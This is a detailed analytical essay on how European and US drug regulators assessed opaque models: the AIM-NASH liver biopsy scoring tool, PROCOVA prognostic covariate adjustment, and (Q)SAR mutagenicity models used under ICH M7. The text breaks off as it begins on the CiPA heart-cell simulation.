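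Kappas from different studies are hard to compare because some researchers weight disagreements by the square of the difference between scores, which usually gives higher values than linear weights. In one study, the same readings by two panels gave a kappa for fibrosis of 0.82 with squared weights and 0.71 with linear ones. PathAI first told the EMA that two older benchmark studies had used linear weights, then corrected this in a second reply in January 2024, also titled *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*. The EMA's opinion still contains the original claim, which makes AIM-NASH look worse beside those studies than it should.

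### What the validation studies found

PathAI first tested the software on slides from trials it had kept out of training, and locked the models once they met its criteria. It had not written down the criteria beforehand for the first of the two test sets. It then showed that pathologists reached much the same diagnoses on a screen as under a microscope, and went on to test the overlays and the scores.

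Three liver pathologists judged the overlays on 160 squares of tissue for each feature, each square half a millimetre wide. An overlay succeeded on a square if it marked enough of the feature, and a separate test checked whether it marked too much. PathAI required the lower end of the 95% interval for each success rate to be above 85%. All the overlays passed the test for marking too much, but the ballooning overlay failed the other test, with a success rate of 87% and an interval from 83% to 91%.

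Most of the shortfall came from one pathologist, who put the success rate at 72%, while the other two put it at 96% and 94%. PathAI explained that this pathologist counted a kind of cell as ballooned that the other two and the network did not. The EMA accepted the explanation but concluded that the study had formally failed. The sampling is another weakness, because PathAI used the tool's own maps to find squares likely to contain each feature before a pathologist made the final choice. Squares where the network had missed the feature entirely were probably less likely to be included.

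Two studies tested the tool's accuracy. In the analytical study, the tool scored 607 biopsies from three drug trials without human help. Two pathologists set the reference score, with a third as tiebreaker, and other pathologists read the biopsies individually. The clinical study used 1,501 biopsies, again from three trials, and the same kind of reference. Eight pathologists read them unaided and six read them with the tool. The table gives each kappa against the reference.

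| Feature | Analytical: pathologists | Analytical: tool alone | Clinical: pathologists | Clinical: tool alone | Clinical: pathologist with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.724 | 0.679 | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.402 | 0.412 | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.430 | 0.597 | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.630 | 0.654 | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

Every comparison met the margin of 0.1. In the clinical study, pathologists with the tool did better than those without it on inflammation and ballooning, the two features human readers disagree on most, and about equally well on the others.

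The EMA pointed out that a panel of pathologists was a more relevant comparison than individual pathologists, because the tool would replace a panel. PathAI therefore combined three pathologists' unaided readings of each biopsy into a consensus and compared the assisted pathologist with that. The consensus agreed with the reference more closely than the assisted pathologist did on steatosis (0.743 against 0.676) and fibrosis (0.719 against 0.655). Both differences were statistically significant but within the margin, and the EMA found the analysis reassuring.

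To test repeatability, PathAI scanned about 145 biopsies on the same scanner on three days. The tool gave the same score 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. With scanners at three sites, the figure was 85% to 91%. The target was to be significantly above 85%, and across sites only ballooning met it. Pairs of pathologists had agreed on 45% to 70% of biopsies. The tool always gives an identical image the same score, but so would a program that gave every slide a 2, so repeatability is useful only in combination with accuracy.

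PathAI presented five completed trials that AIM-NASH had rescored without a pathologist. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the rescoring showed a statistically significant benefit that the original pathologist's scores had not. In a semaglutide trial, it reduced the measured effect of the lower doses. The EMA took these changes in opposite directions as a sign that the tool does not favour drugs. That is reasonable evidence against a consistent bias, but nobody knows which set of scores was closer to the truth.

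### 46 questions, and none about mechanism

The EMA sent PathAI 39 questions in October 2023 and seven more in January 2024. The table sorts each question by the kind of evidence needed to answer its main request. Validation covers test results and their meaning. Provenance covers the origin or handling of slides, annotations and software, and change control covers later modifications. Use covers the workflow, the users, the wording of the context of use, and security. Mechanism would cover questions about how either network gets from its input to its output.

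| | First list | Second list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Validation | 22 | 4 | 26 |
| Provenance | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Change control | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Use | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 39 | 7 | 46 |

Another reader might move a few questions between the other rows, but it would be hard to put any in the first row. The closest is a remark at the end of question 17, which is mainly about the user instructions. The EMA wrote there that PathAI "might consider incorporating explainability measures into the web-based platforms". In its answer, PathAI described the instructions but did not take up the suggestion.

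In question 14, the EMA asked how useful the overlays were, given the failed ballooning test and users' lukewarm ratings. Pathologists in the clinical study had called the overlays useful or very useful between 35% and 44% of the time, and were mostly neutral otherwise. PathAI replied that the overlays help with "model interpretability" and pointed out that assisted pathologists had outperformed unassisted ones. But the tool alone had done as well as the assisted pathologists, so the improvement could have come entirely from the tool's scores.

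The EMA also asked why agreement on fibrosis and inflammation was lower in some trials than in others. An account of the model's mechanism might have helped answer this, but PathAI looked for the reason in the slides. One of its pathologists re-read a sample of slides from the trial with the lowest agreement on fibrosis and found faint staining and many cases on the border between stages 3 and 4.

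PathAI described the networks in its submission, and the EMA called the approach adequate. The agency had also discussed the development plan with the company in 2021. But the assessors did not ask PathAI in any of the 46 questions to show that a more transparent model would have been inadequate, which is the condition for black-box models in the agency's reflection paper.

### Too few mild cases

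Question 3 concerned rare stages of the disease. Of the 6,215 images used to train the fibrosis maps, only 3.6% showed stage 0 and 4.5% showed stage 1, because most trials exclude patients with little scarring. PathAI had tried to compensate by adding altered copies of the images and by showing the scoring network the rare stages more often. The EMA asked for separate results for each score and, in its second list, for more detail on fibrosis.

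The results showed a clear weakness at stage 1. The reference panel had put 170 biopsies at this stage. PathAI reported how pathologists using the tool had scored them:

| Fibrosis stage with the tool | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the 170 biopsies | 34 | 59 | 62 | 15 | 0 |

They matched the panel on 35% of these biopsies, while unaided pathologists matched it on 60%. In 77 cases, or 45%, the patient would have appeared to have stage 2 or 3 and could have entered a trial meant for those stages. Overall agreement for stage 1 was still higher with the tool (87% against 84%), because it also counts the much larger number of biopsies that both the panel and the tool placed at some other stage.

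PathAI then used biopsies from before and after treatment in two trials to check whether such errors would distort the measurement of a drug's effect. Fibrosis had improved in 21% of patients by the panel's scores and in 24% by the assisted scores, but the two methods agreed on whether a given patient had improved only 78% of the time. Scoring every patient as not improved would have matched the panel about 79% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement between the two methods was a kappa of roughly 0.37. Unaided pathologists did hardly better, so the problem lies mainly with biopsies and only partly with the tool. In a trial, such errors would tend to make the difference between drug and placebo harder to detect.

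The EMA wrote that it "remains debatable" whether the weakness at stage 1 is systematic or due to chance. Chance seems unlikely, because the 95% interval for the shortfall runs from 18 to 34 percentage points and the analytical study, which drew partly on the same trials, had found a similar gap. The agency accepted a monitoring plan under which PathAI will collect extra cases of the rare stages and compare the tool's scores with a panel's.

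The two-stage design would have allowed a more direct check. Someone could have opened the overlays for the 77 biopsies to see whether the first network had marked too much scar or the second had scored a correct map wrongly. PathAI would need better annotations to fix the first error, and more scored slides from mild cases to fix the second. The EMA did not ask for this check, and PathAI did not offer it.

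### Readings that were missing

Question 4 was about slides without readings, which PathAI had left out of its analysis. Drug trials normally have to account for every patient, because leaving out the difficult ones can make a treatment look better than it is. The EMA asked for a new analysis with the missing readings filled in.

PathAI filled in the missing scores in four ways, pairing a best or worst case for the tool with a best or worst case for the pathologists. In a best case, the missing score matched the reference exactly, and in a worst case it was as far from the reference as the scale allowed. In the clinical study, the tool met the margin under all four combinations.

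In the analytical study, AIM-NASH failed to show non-inferiority to the pathologists once, on steatosis. The tool had no missing scores there, but 95 of the pathologists' 1,997 readings were missing. When all 95 were counted as perfect, the pathologists' kappa rose to 0.740, while the tool's stayed at 0.679. The confidence interval for the difference was −0.109 to −0.010, with its lower end just below the limit of −0.1. The *p*-value for non-inferiority was 0.052, and passing required 0.025 or less. The EMA called the result borderline and accepted the main analysis.

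That decision was fair, since no pathologist would score perfectly on slides that pathologists had been unable to read. The request was still worthwhile because it showed that, of the conclusions for the four features, only the one for steatosis depended on a small number of readings.

### What counts as a major change

PathAI had promised to validate the tool again after any "major change", and the EMA asked in question 2 what that meant. PathAI defined it as any change that affects safety or effectiveness, such as a new context of use, launch in another country, new features or new equipment. The examples did not include retraining the networks on more data, although the EMA had asked about expanded training populations.

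The EMA was also worried that many small changes might add up to a large one. PathAI first answered that the pathologist's involvement would help to evaluate such changes. The EMA raised the issue again in its second list, asking who would keep track of the changes. PathAI then said it would assess each change together with all earlier changes since its last submission to a regulator, and before release would report to the agency anything that affected safety or effectiveness.

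PathAI updated AIM-NASH from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 during the test on held-out slides that preceded the lock, and three more versions followed the lock. PathAI classified all these changes as low-risk.

The EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so it qualified only the locked version. A drug company that uses the tool must document every later change, even a minor one, in its own application for approval. If major changes accumulate, PathAI may have to seek qualification again. The agency also warned that the tool could get worse without any change to the software, for example if laboratories prepare slides differently. It admitted that regulators had no established way of managing this.

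### One pathologist and one scanner

PathAI originally proposed a tool that "aids the pathologist". The EMA's final wording, which PathAI accepted, specifies a single central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 trials of MASH drugs. The pathologist confirms that the sample is good enough, looks for signs of other diseases, and accepts or rejects each of the four scores. Trials may use the tool to select patients and to measure the outcome. The EMA excluded its use for the final endpoint of progression to cirrhosis, which the studies had not been designed to confirm.

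The slides must come from one model of scanner, the Aperio AT2. PathAI had tested the tool only on the AT2, and even then the scores had varied between sites. A company using a different scanner would need new validation data, however similar its images looked.

PathAI approached the FDA, which has a separate qualification programme, in January 2020, before it approached the EMA. The FDA sent three memoranda between January 2021 and March 2022 on whether PathAI's qualification plan was ready for review, and requested further information in February 2023. It qualified AIM-NASH in December 2025, about nine months after the EMA. Like the EMA, it qualified the tool as an aid to a pathologist, who remains responsible for the final reading. PathAI gave the EMA the dates of its exchanges with the FDA but not the questions, so the published European file does not show whether the FDA asked about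 mechanism.

### Can the pathologist catch the tool's mistakes?

The EMA considered gaps in the training data less serious because a qualified pathologist would always be involved, and it excused the failed overlay test partly for the same reason. But the workflow gives the pathologist less power than "accepting or rejecting" suggests. A pathologist who disagrees with a score by one point has to let it stand. Only a disagreement of two points or more sends the slide to a second pathologist, and if the two cannot agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

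In the clinical study, the reviewing pathologists disagreed with the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%. Their review therefore raised the kappa only slightly, by 0.003 or less for three of the features and by 0.017 for fibrosis.

The EMA noticed the pattern while reviewing PathAI's submission and wrote that "the usefulness of the manual supervision should also be justified on data". PathAI answered with arguments rather than data. It said that a new kind of drug or a different staining method might cause the tool to make errors, and that the tool cannot assess whether a sample is adequate or detect another disease. These are good reasons to keep a pathologist, but they don't show how often a pathologist would notice a wrong score.

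PathAI's reason for the two-point rule is that pathologists are inconsistent and may lean towards the score that lets a borderline patient into the trial. If they could change every score by a point, much of the disagreement that the tool is supposed to remove would return. Because of the rule, pathologists who used the tool on the same slides were mostly confirming the same number, which explains why they agreed almost perfectly, with kappas between 0.91 and 1.

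As a result, review cannot correct one-point errors, which matter most in these trials. Such an error can place a patient with stage 1 fibrosis at stage 2, or make a patient's fibrosis appear to improve by one stage when it hasn't. The same limitation applies to PathAI's first answer about accumulated software changes. An update that shifted thousands of scores by one point would pass every individual review, though the monitoring plan, which tracks one-point disagreements, might detect it.

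Even reviewers with full authority tend to follow a computer's suggestion. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Liver pathologists may behave differently, and their frequent one-point disagreements show that they did not approve every score, but like the radiologists, they see the tool's answer before giving their own.

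PathAI could measure how well the pathologists' review catches errors by adding slides whose scores are deliberately wrong by two or three points and counting how many the pathologists reject. None of the studies in the EMA's opinion did this. A trial could also have the pathologist score a sample of slides before seeing the tool's result, which would reveal a one-point drift that the normal workflow lets through.

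The EMA advised drug companies to run a different kind of check, testing whether a drug's measured effect changes when the tool's own scores replace the human ones for the rejected slides. With so few rejections, the two results will usually be almost identical, even if the tool is wrong about the other slides.

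## PROCOVA: a trial design that tolerates an unexplained model

When AIM-NASH scores a biopsy wrongly, the error becomes part of the trial's result. More than two years before it accepted that tool, the EMA qualified PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment), a way of using a model that keeps most of the model's errors out of the result. The method comes from the San Francisco company Unlearn.AI. A model trained on past patients predicts how each participant in a new trial would fare on the control treatment, usually a placebo, and statisticians use the prediction when they compare the groups. The EMA qualified this statistical method, but no particular model.

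### One more baseline variable

People in a trial differ before anyone treats them. In Alzheimer's disease, for instance, some patients decline quickly and others slowly whatever they take, and this variation can hide the effect of a drug. Statisticians have long reduced the problem with analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which adjusts for facts recorded at the start, such as age or a first test score. PROCOVA does the same with a computed fact, the *prognostic score*:

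Yᵢ = β₀ + β₁Wᵢ + β₂Mᵢ + εᵢ

Here *Y* is the outcome of participant *i*, *W* is 1 for the drug and 0 for the control, *M* is the prognostic score and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient β₁ is the estimated effect of the drug. The score may come from a deep network with thousands of inputs, but it enters the regression as one number per participant.

The idea is older than the company. During the EMA's consultation, Novartis pointed out that a large trial of the blood-pressure drug losartan, published in 2002, had adjusted for the Framingham score, a standard estimate of heart disease risk.

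### Why a wrong model does not create a false effect

Fitting the regression by least squares gives

β̂₁ = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − β̂₂(M̄₁ − M̄₀)

where the bars are averages, with 1 for the drug group and 0 for the control group. The first bracket is the plain difference in outcomes. The second corrects for any difference in how the groups were expected to do. Suppose patients lose 5.0 points on a memory test with the drug and 7.0 with placebo, but the drug group happened to include sicker people, whose predicted loss was 0.4 points greater on average. If β̂₂ is 0.5, the adjusted effect is −2.0 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 2.2 points saved instead of 2.0.

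Patients are assigned to the drug at random, and the score uses only information from before the assignment, so M̄₁ − M̄₀ is zero on average, however bad the score is. If the model's predictions are noise, β̂₂ will be close to zero and the correction will almost vanish. If the model predicts five points too much decline for everybody, the five points cancel in the difference. If it has learned which laboratory analysed the blood, as the faulty blood-pressure model did, randomisation will have spread each laboratory's patients over both groups.

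In *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020), Schuler, Walsh and colleagues at Unlearn prove the general result for a version of the regression with extra interaction terms. They show that in large samples the estimate centres on the true average effect and the false-positive rate stays at its nominal level, whatever the prognostic model. The EMA agrees in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) that these properties are "not dependent on the choice or performance of the prognostic model".

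A poor model improves precision less than a good one. In Unlearn's simulations, a model trained on the trial's population reduced the mean squared error of the estimated effect by 76%, but one trained on a different population reduced it by only 11%.

### 300 participants instead of 400

With two groups of equal size, *n* participants in total and outcomes that vary equally in both groups, the variance of the estimated effect is approximately

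Var(β̂₁) = (4σ²/n)(1 − ρ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and ρ the correlation between score and outcome. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 0.5², or 25%. A trial of 300 participants is then as precise as an unadjusted trial of 400, since 300/0.75 = 400.

The saving is real only if the correlation is. Suppose a sponsor wants an 80% chance (power) of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, which takes 400 participants without adjustment. Counting on a correlation of 0.5, it enrols 300. With the usual two-sided 5% test, the power is about

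Φ( √n × 0.28 / [2√(1 − ρ²)] − 1.96 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| True correlation | Participants needed for 80% power | Power with 300 | False positives if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 364 | 72% | 5% |
| 0 | 400 | 68% | 5% |

If the true correlation is 0.3, the chance of missing a drug that works rises from 20% to 28%. This is a risk not only for the sponsor but also for the participants, who will have taken part in a trial that was too small, and for patients, who may lose a useful medicine.

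Unlearn tried the method on a finished trial of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, in 402 people with Alzheimer's disease. Its deep-learning model, trained on records of other patients, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.43 with outcomes. After reducing that figure by a tenth as a precaution, the company calculated that 343 participants would have been enough. A reanalysis with 343 participants gave a confidence interval almost exactly as wide as the original, and DHA showed no benefit in either analysis. The EMA considered the exercise supportive of the method but objected that Unlearn had left out patients who quit the trial, an omission a regulator would not accept in a real application.

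Much of this saving may be available without a complicated model. In the version of this analysis that Schuler and colleagues describe, a random forest reached a correlation of 0.44, while one part of the memory test, taken at the start, reached 0.39 by itself. Using the model instead of that one measurement saves a further 1 − (1 − 0.44²)/(1 − 0.39²), or 5%. If the model's correlation were a tenth lower, this further saving would be less than 1%.

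### Where the guarantee runs out

Everything above depends on computing the score from information recorded before treatment. Suppose a drug prevents two points of decline, and someone updates the scores with blood tests from week four, when the drug is already working. The treated patients' scores then predict 1.5 points less decline. If β̂₂ is 1, the adjustment subtracts those 1.5 points and leaves an apparent effect of 0.5. A more accurate model would hide more of the effect, because its scores would include more of the drug's benefit.

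The sponsor must also finalize the model before seeing the results, as the EMA wants for any model in a pivotal trial. The agency pointed to this safeguard when the drug company MSD warned during the consultation that sponsors might choose among several models based on their results.

In small trials the mathematics is only approximate. The EMA therefore wants tests based on the *t*-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the variance, and a correction to the robust standard errors that Unlearn proposed. A model trained on untreated patients may also predict worse for treated ones, and ordinary standard errors can then produce too many false positives if the groups differ in size.

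The EMA's qualification covers only continuous outcomes, such as a test score, analysed with a linear model. For outcomes such as survival or recovery, adjusting for a covariate can change which treatment effect is being estimated. The FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) gives an example in which a drug multiplies the odds of success by 8.0 both in patients with a certain biomarker and in patients without it, but by 4.8 in all patients combined. Both figures are correct, because the first compares patients with the same biomarker status and the second compares whole populations.

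If the covariate is an opaque score, the first kind of figure describes patients with the same score, and there may be nobody who knows what those patients have in common. Andreas Brandt, a statistician at the German drug regulator BfArM, concludes in *Covariate Adjustment* (2023) that such scores are not currently advisable in these models, though he was giving his personal views. An explanation of the model would help people understand the result here. The sponsor could instead avoid the problem by using one of the methods the FDA describes for averaging back to the whole population.

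### What the EMA asked for

Unlearn's application contained six questions, all about the statistics and their use in trials. The EMA's second list of issues, from December 2021, covered stratified randomisation, subgroups, missing data, overlap between the score and other covariates, and the choice between PROCOVA and simpler adjustment. None required an explanation of how a model reaches its predictions.

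Unlearn's *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021* (2021) quotes at length from a handbook for trial statisticians. The handbook advises against PROCOVA if nobody has measured the correlation on data that the model did not learn from. Those data should come from patients who would meet the new trial's main entry criteria. The sponsor then multiplies the correlation by about 0.95 if it held up in two or more such datasets, or 0.90 if it held up in one. The sponsor also tries lower values if, for example, the standard treatment has changed.

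These margins are small. In the example above, planning with a correlation of 0.9 × 0.5 would raise the trial from 300 to 319 participants. If the true correlation were 0.3, the power would still be only 75%. The EMA accepted the factors as rules of thumb but warned that they may not cover every uncertainty, and preferred to see how power changes under different assumptions.

It also required the sponsor to justify an advantage over ordinary ANCOVA and to keep the trial large enough for its other purposes, including safety. A prognostic score cannot make up for the safety data lost in a smaller trial. In the example, cutting the trial from 400 people to 300 leaves 150 on the drug instead of 200, which lowers the chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1% of patients from 87% to 78%.

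The EMA declined to qualify any procedure for building the model, so each sponsor has to show that its own model suits its trial. In effect, the sponsor must validate the model and document its provenance, mainly to protect the sample-size calculation.

In its consultation responses, *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™) with responses* (2022), the EMA told the trade group EuropaBio that understanding the model's covariates would be valuable but is "not a pre-requisite" for using it. Novartis objected to Unlearn's description of the method as easy to explain, since the score may come from a black box. The EMA agreed that "explainability needs to be addressed" but took no action.

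Two academic statisticians, Kelly Van Lancker and Stijn Vansteelandt, accepted that PROCOVA is valid but still advised against it. They argued that a sponsor can train a model on the trial's own data using a procedure fixed in advance, and that in large trials, historical data in theory add nothing to this approach unless one makes untestable assumptions. The EMA replied that a lack of evidence for an advantage was no reason to recommend against PROCOVA, and added a statement that it was not singling out any method as the best.

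### The FDA's position, and few trials so far

The FDA has not qualified PROCOVA. Its 2023 guidance accepts adjustment with a linear model even when the model misdescribes how the covariates relate to the outcome, as long as the sponsor specifies the analysis in advance. It also notes that calculating the sample size without adjustment is often more cautious. The guidance does not cover machine-learning methods of adjustment, which might seem to rule out PROCOVA.

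The FDA told Unlearn otherwise, in comments that Charles Fisher of Unlearn reproduced in *US FDA comments on Unlearn’s PROCOVA methodology* (2024). The agency had turned the method down for a pilot programme on novel approaches because existing guidance already covered it. It agreed with the EMA that PROCOVA is a special case of ANCOVA, and wrote that the method "does not appear to deviate from our guidance". Presumably the exclusion does not apply because the machine learning is finished before the trial begins. The FDA added that PROCOVA may or may not be more precise than traditional adjustment.

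After the EMA published its draft opinion, Unlearn wrote in *Success is never a straight line* that every trial should use its approach. But according to minutes from EFSPI (2026), the European federation of industry statisticians, statisticians from the European regulatory network reported at a meeting in May 2026 that only a few submissions had used composite covariates of this kind, and not many had used machine learning. The regulators also called such covariates problematic because they "are not interpretable", and doubted whether sponsors should reduce sample sizes because of covariates at all.

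The industry statisticians asked why a score that serves only to improve precision needs to be interpretable. They have the better argument when a large trial uses a linear model to estimate the average effect, and the 2022 opinion supports them. The regulators' related worry that every company will bring its own score is harder to dismiss, because assessors would have to judge the rationale for each one.

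Brandt's slides include a case that tests how far one accepts the argument. In the only pivotal trial of a drug, adjusting for a black-box score turns a borderline result (*p* = 0.08) into a convincing one (*p* = 0.01). The second *p*-value is valid if the sponsor specified the score in advance, and a reviewer can still examine it without knowing how the model works. Greater precision alone would produce that change only if the correlation between score and outcome were about 0.73, far above the 0.43 in the Alzheimer's example. If the correlation is weaker, much of the change must have come from a chance imbalance between the groups, which the reviewer can measure by comparing their average scores.

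### When predictions replace control patients

Unlearn calls its forecasts "digital twins", a name that could equally suggest a trial in which simulated patients take the place of real ones. The same model would then need far more scrutiny. With no control group, the estimated effect is

Ȳ₁ − M̄₁

and nothing cancels the model's errors. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the model predicts 1.5 points more decline than patients would really have on placebo, perhaps because ordinary care has improved since its training data were collected. The drug will appear to prevent 1.5 points of decline. If individual outcomes differ from their predictions with a standard deviation of 9 points, a trial of 200 treated patients will wrongly find a benefit about 65% of the time. With 800 patients, it will do so more than 99% of the time, because a larger trial measures the wrong quantity more precisely.

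Replacing only half of the control group with predictions would still leave a bias of 0.75 points. Schuler and colleagues similarly criticize methods that add past patients to a trial or use them to set prior expectations. These methods can increase power but cannot strictly control false positives.

A reviewer of such a trial would want to know exactly where the training data came from and how treatment has changed since. An explanation of how the model works could also help, for example by showing that its forecasts depend on a measurement that hospitals now take differently. In PROCOVA, the same fault would only widen the confidence interval. In the FDA draft's terms, the model has little influence on the conclusion about the drug, though it may considerably influence the size of the trial.

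A sponsor can therefore sometimes make an explanation unnecessary by changing what the model does in the trial. This was not possible for Drug A, whose model determines who goes home before anyone can compare outcomes. AIM-NASH benefits partly, because in a blinded, randomised trial most of its errors affect both groups alike. But a drug that changed the appearance of liver tissue without healing it could cause errors in one group only. Such a drug could not affect a PROCOVA score, which is fixed before the first dose.

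## Where drug regulators do weigh mechanism: impurities, heart rhythm and treatments for very few patients

PROCOVA doesn't need an explanation of its model because randomisation keeps the model's errors out of the result. But no randomised trial can answer some questions about a medicine. A trace impurity might give one extra patient in 100,000 cancer over a lifetime. A dangerous heart rhythm may appear only after a drug has been on the market for years, and some genetic diseases have only a handful of known patients. Regulators do consider mechanism in these three areas. This usually means how a molecule acts in the body, which matters here because a model or a treatment was built on it.

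### Two predictions instead of a laboratory test

Every manufactured drug contains small amounts of other chemicals, left over from its synthesis or formed as it ages. A few of these can react with DNA and cause mutations, which may lead to cancer. Companies find and limit these impurities by following ICH's M7 guideline, *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023). The standard laboratory check is the Ames test. Technicians take bacteria that cannot make an essential nutrient, expose them to the chemical, and count the colonies that regain the ability through a mutation.

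A synthesis can produce many impurities, and some are hard to isolate in large enough amounts to test. ICH therefore accepts computer predictions based on chemical structure, known as (Q)SAR, short for (quantitative) structure-activity relationships. The software in the trofinetide file was of this general type.

ICH asks for two models, one based on expert rules and one statistical. For the rule-based model, chemists write down the structures that should raise an alert, usually with the reason. Aromatic amines, for example, raise an alert because liver enzymes can turn them into a form that binds to DNA. The statistical model learns from past test results which fragments or properties go with a positive Ames test. If neither model raises an alert, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it.

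If there is a relevant alert, the company can either keep the impurity below a limit, by default 1.5 micrograms a day for long-term treatment, or run the Ames test. A properly conducted negative test overrides any concern based on structure. Regulators therefore accept chemical theory in place of the experiment, but follow the experimental result if the two conflict.

In one exception, theory extends an experimental result to an untested compound. Suppose an impurity contains an alerting group that the drug also contains, in the same position and chemical surroundings. If the drug has passed the Ames test, ICH lets the company treat the impurity as non-mutagenic too. The inference depends on knowing which part of the molecule would cause mutations.

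### When both models miss the same mutagen

Two models are better than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each model misses 20% of mutagens. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same chemicals, both will miss 20%, and the second model adds nothing. In between, the share is

0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8

where *r* is the correlation between their errors.

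| Correlation between the errors | Mutagens that both models miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 |

The two models' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the chemists who write the rules for one and the developers who train the other, statistical model rely largely on the same published Ames tests. If nobody has tested a certain class of chemicals, the rules won't cover it and the statistical model will have no examples to learn from.

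A mutagen that both models miss could matter, because EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) confirms that an impurity with two negative predictions needs no further genetic testing at amounts up to 1 milligram a day. That is more than 600 times the default limit of 1.5 micrograms a day for a suspected mutagen. That limit is deliberately cautious, and most missed mutagens would be present in amounts far below 1 milligram, but the models are the main protection here.

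Using two models produces more false alarms than using one. If each wrongly flags 15% of harmless chemicals, independently of the other, about 28% of harmless chemicals will get an alert from at least one model. A company can settle most of these false alarms with an Ames test, so ICH can reasonably take an alert from either model seriously.

### What the expert reviewer adds

ICH allows an expert to review any prediction, whether positive, negative, conflicting or inconclusive. For example, a chemist might notice that a strongly acidic group next to an aromatic amine makes the usual reaction with DNA less likely. Review becomes more important when the chemical is outside one model's domain, the range of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable. The company cannot then count the missing prediction as negative. According to the EMA, the expert may compare the impurity with similar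 chemicals that have been through the Ames test, examine whether its structure could react with DNA, or run another validated model of the same kind.

Before the guideline was final, *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* reported two surveys of drug companies. At every company, at least 78% of the chemicals that rule-based systems cleared were in fact negative, and expert review often raised the figure above 90%. This suggests that review helps, although some of the improvement may have come from test data on similar chemicals instead of reasoning about mechanism. The percentages depend on how many mutagens were in each company's collection, so they can't be compared directly with the 20% miss rate above.

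The EMA considers it unlikely that a mutagen would fall outside a model's domain, because chemists understand well how a chemical's structure relates to DNA damage. This claim covers untested chemicals, so no validation set could support it alone. It also relies on the theory linking structure to DNA damage being nearly complete as well as correct.

Even a complete theory only helps with impurities that somebody thinks of. In 2018 regulators in many countries recalled batches of the blood-pressure drug valsartan that contained NDMA, a potent carcinogen of a long-known type. Any chemist would have recognised its structure as dangerous, but a manufacturer had changed its process years earlier and nobody had realised that the new one could produce NDMA. The failure concerned the product's history, which is closer to provenance than to mechanism.

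### The OECD's fifth principle

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed five principles for validating these models in 2004, and ICH expects companies to use models that follow them. A model should have:

1. a defined endpoint, which for M7 is the result of a standard Ames test;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
4. appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictivity;
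5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

Only the fifth principle has a qualification. Applying it to M7 means checking whether there is enough information, such as the specific chemical properties the model uses, to judge mechanistic relevance. A developer could satisfy this by disclosing those properties, without proving that each one causes mutations.

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) turns the principles into checklists for regulators. The OECD also asks developers when they settled on the mechanism. Chemists may choose fragments because they expect them to react with DNA, then check that against the data, or an algorithm may choose the fragments and somebody looks for a chemical reason afterwards. The OECD accepts both approaches, but the first gives stronger evidence because the data could have contradicted the chemists. A specialist given 50 predictive fragments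 can probably think of a reason for most of them, including any that are there by chance.

The framework's main novelty is that it covers individual predictions as well as models, since a valid model can still be wrong about a particular chemical. For each prediction, the input must be correct, the chemical must be within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose. Mechanism comes up again under reliability, because an assessor who knows the mechanism can tell which predictions need a closer check. For example, skin allergies start when a substance binds to proteins, so if a model predicts that a substance known to do this will not cause an allergy, the OECD wants an additional explanation before anyone relies on the prediction.

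The framework also addresses the problem in the table by giving more weight to agreement between two models if they differ in their training data, their method or the chemical properties they use. Agreement reduces the overall uncertainty only if the models have different weaknesses. In 2024 the OECD issued a second edition, which adds a standard form for reporting results based on several predictions.

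The chemistry came from experiments on the chemicals, not from the models. In the 1960s and 1970s, James and Elizabeth Miller showed that many carcinogens bind readily to DNA, either in their original form or after the body converts them. Bruce Ames's bacterial test then let laboratories test whether thousands of chemicals caused mutations. A structural alert summarises that work, so a reviewer can trust the reason behind it without first trusting the software.

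### A simulated heart cell and 28 drugs

Some drugs cause torsade de pointes, a fast, irregular heart rhythm that can kill. Between 1990 and 2001, eight drugs for conditions unrelated to the heart left the US market because of it. Regulators responded with two ICH guidelines, S7B and E14, under which companies test whether a drug blocks a potassium channel called hERG and whether it lengthens the QT interval, a section of the electrocardiogram. These tests catch dangerous drugs but also flag safe ones, so companies may abandon a useful medicine.

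In 2013 the FDA and two research consortia proposed a replacement, the Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA). Laboratories measure how strongly a drug blocks several of the channels that carry charged particles into and out of heart cells. Researchers then enter the results into a computer model that simulates the beat of a human heart cell.

The simulation yields a single number for ranking drugs, called qNet. Li (2017) defined it as the total charge carried by six currents:

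I_net = I_CaL + I_NaL + I_Kr + I_Ks + I_K1 + I_to

qNet = ∫ I_net dt

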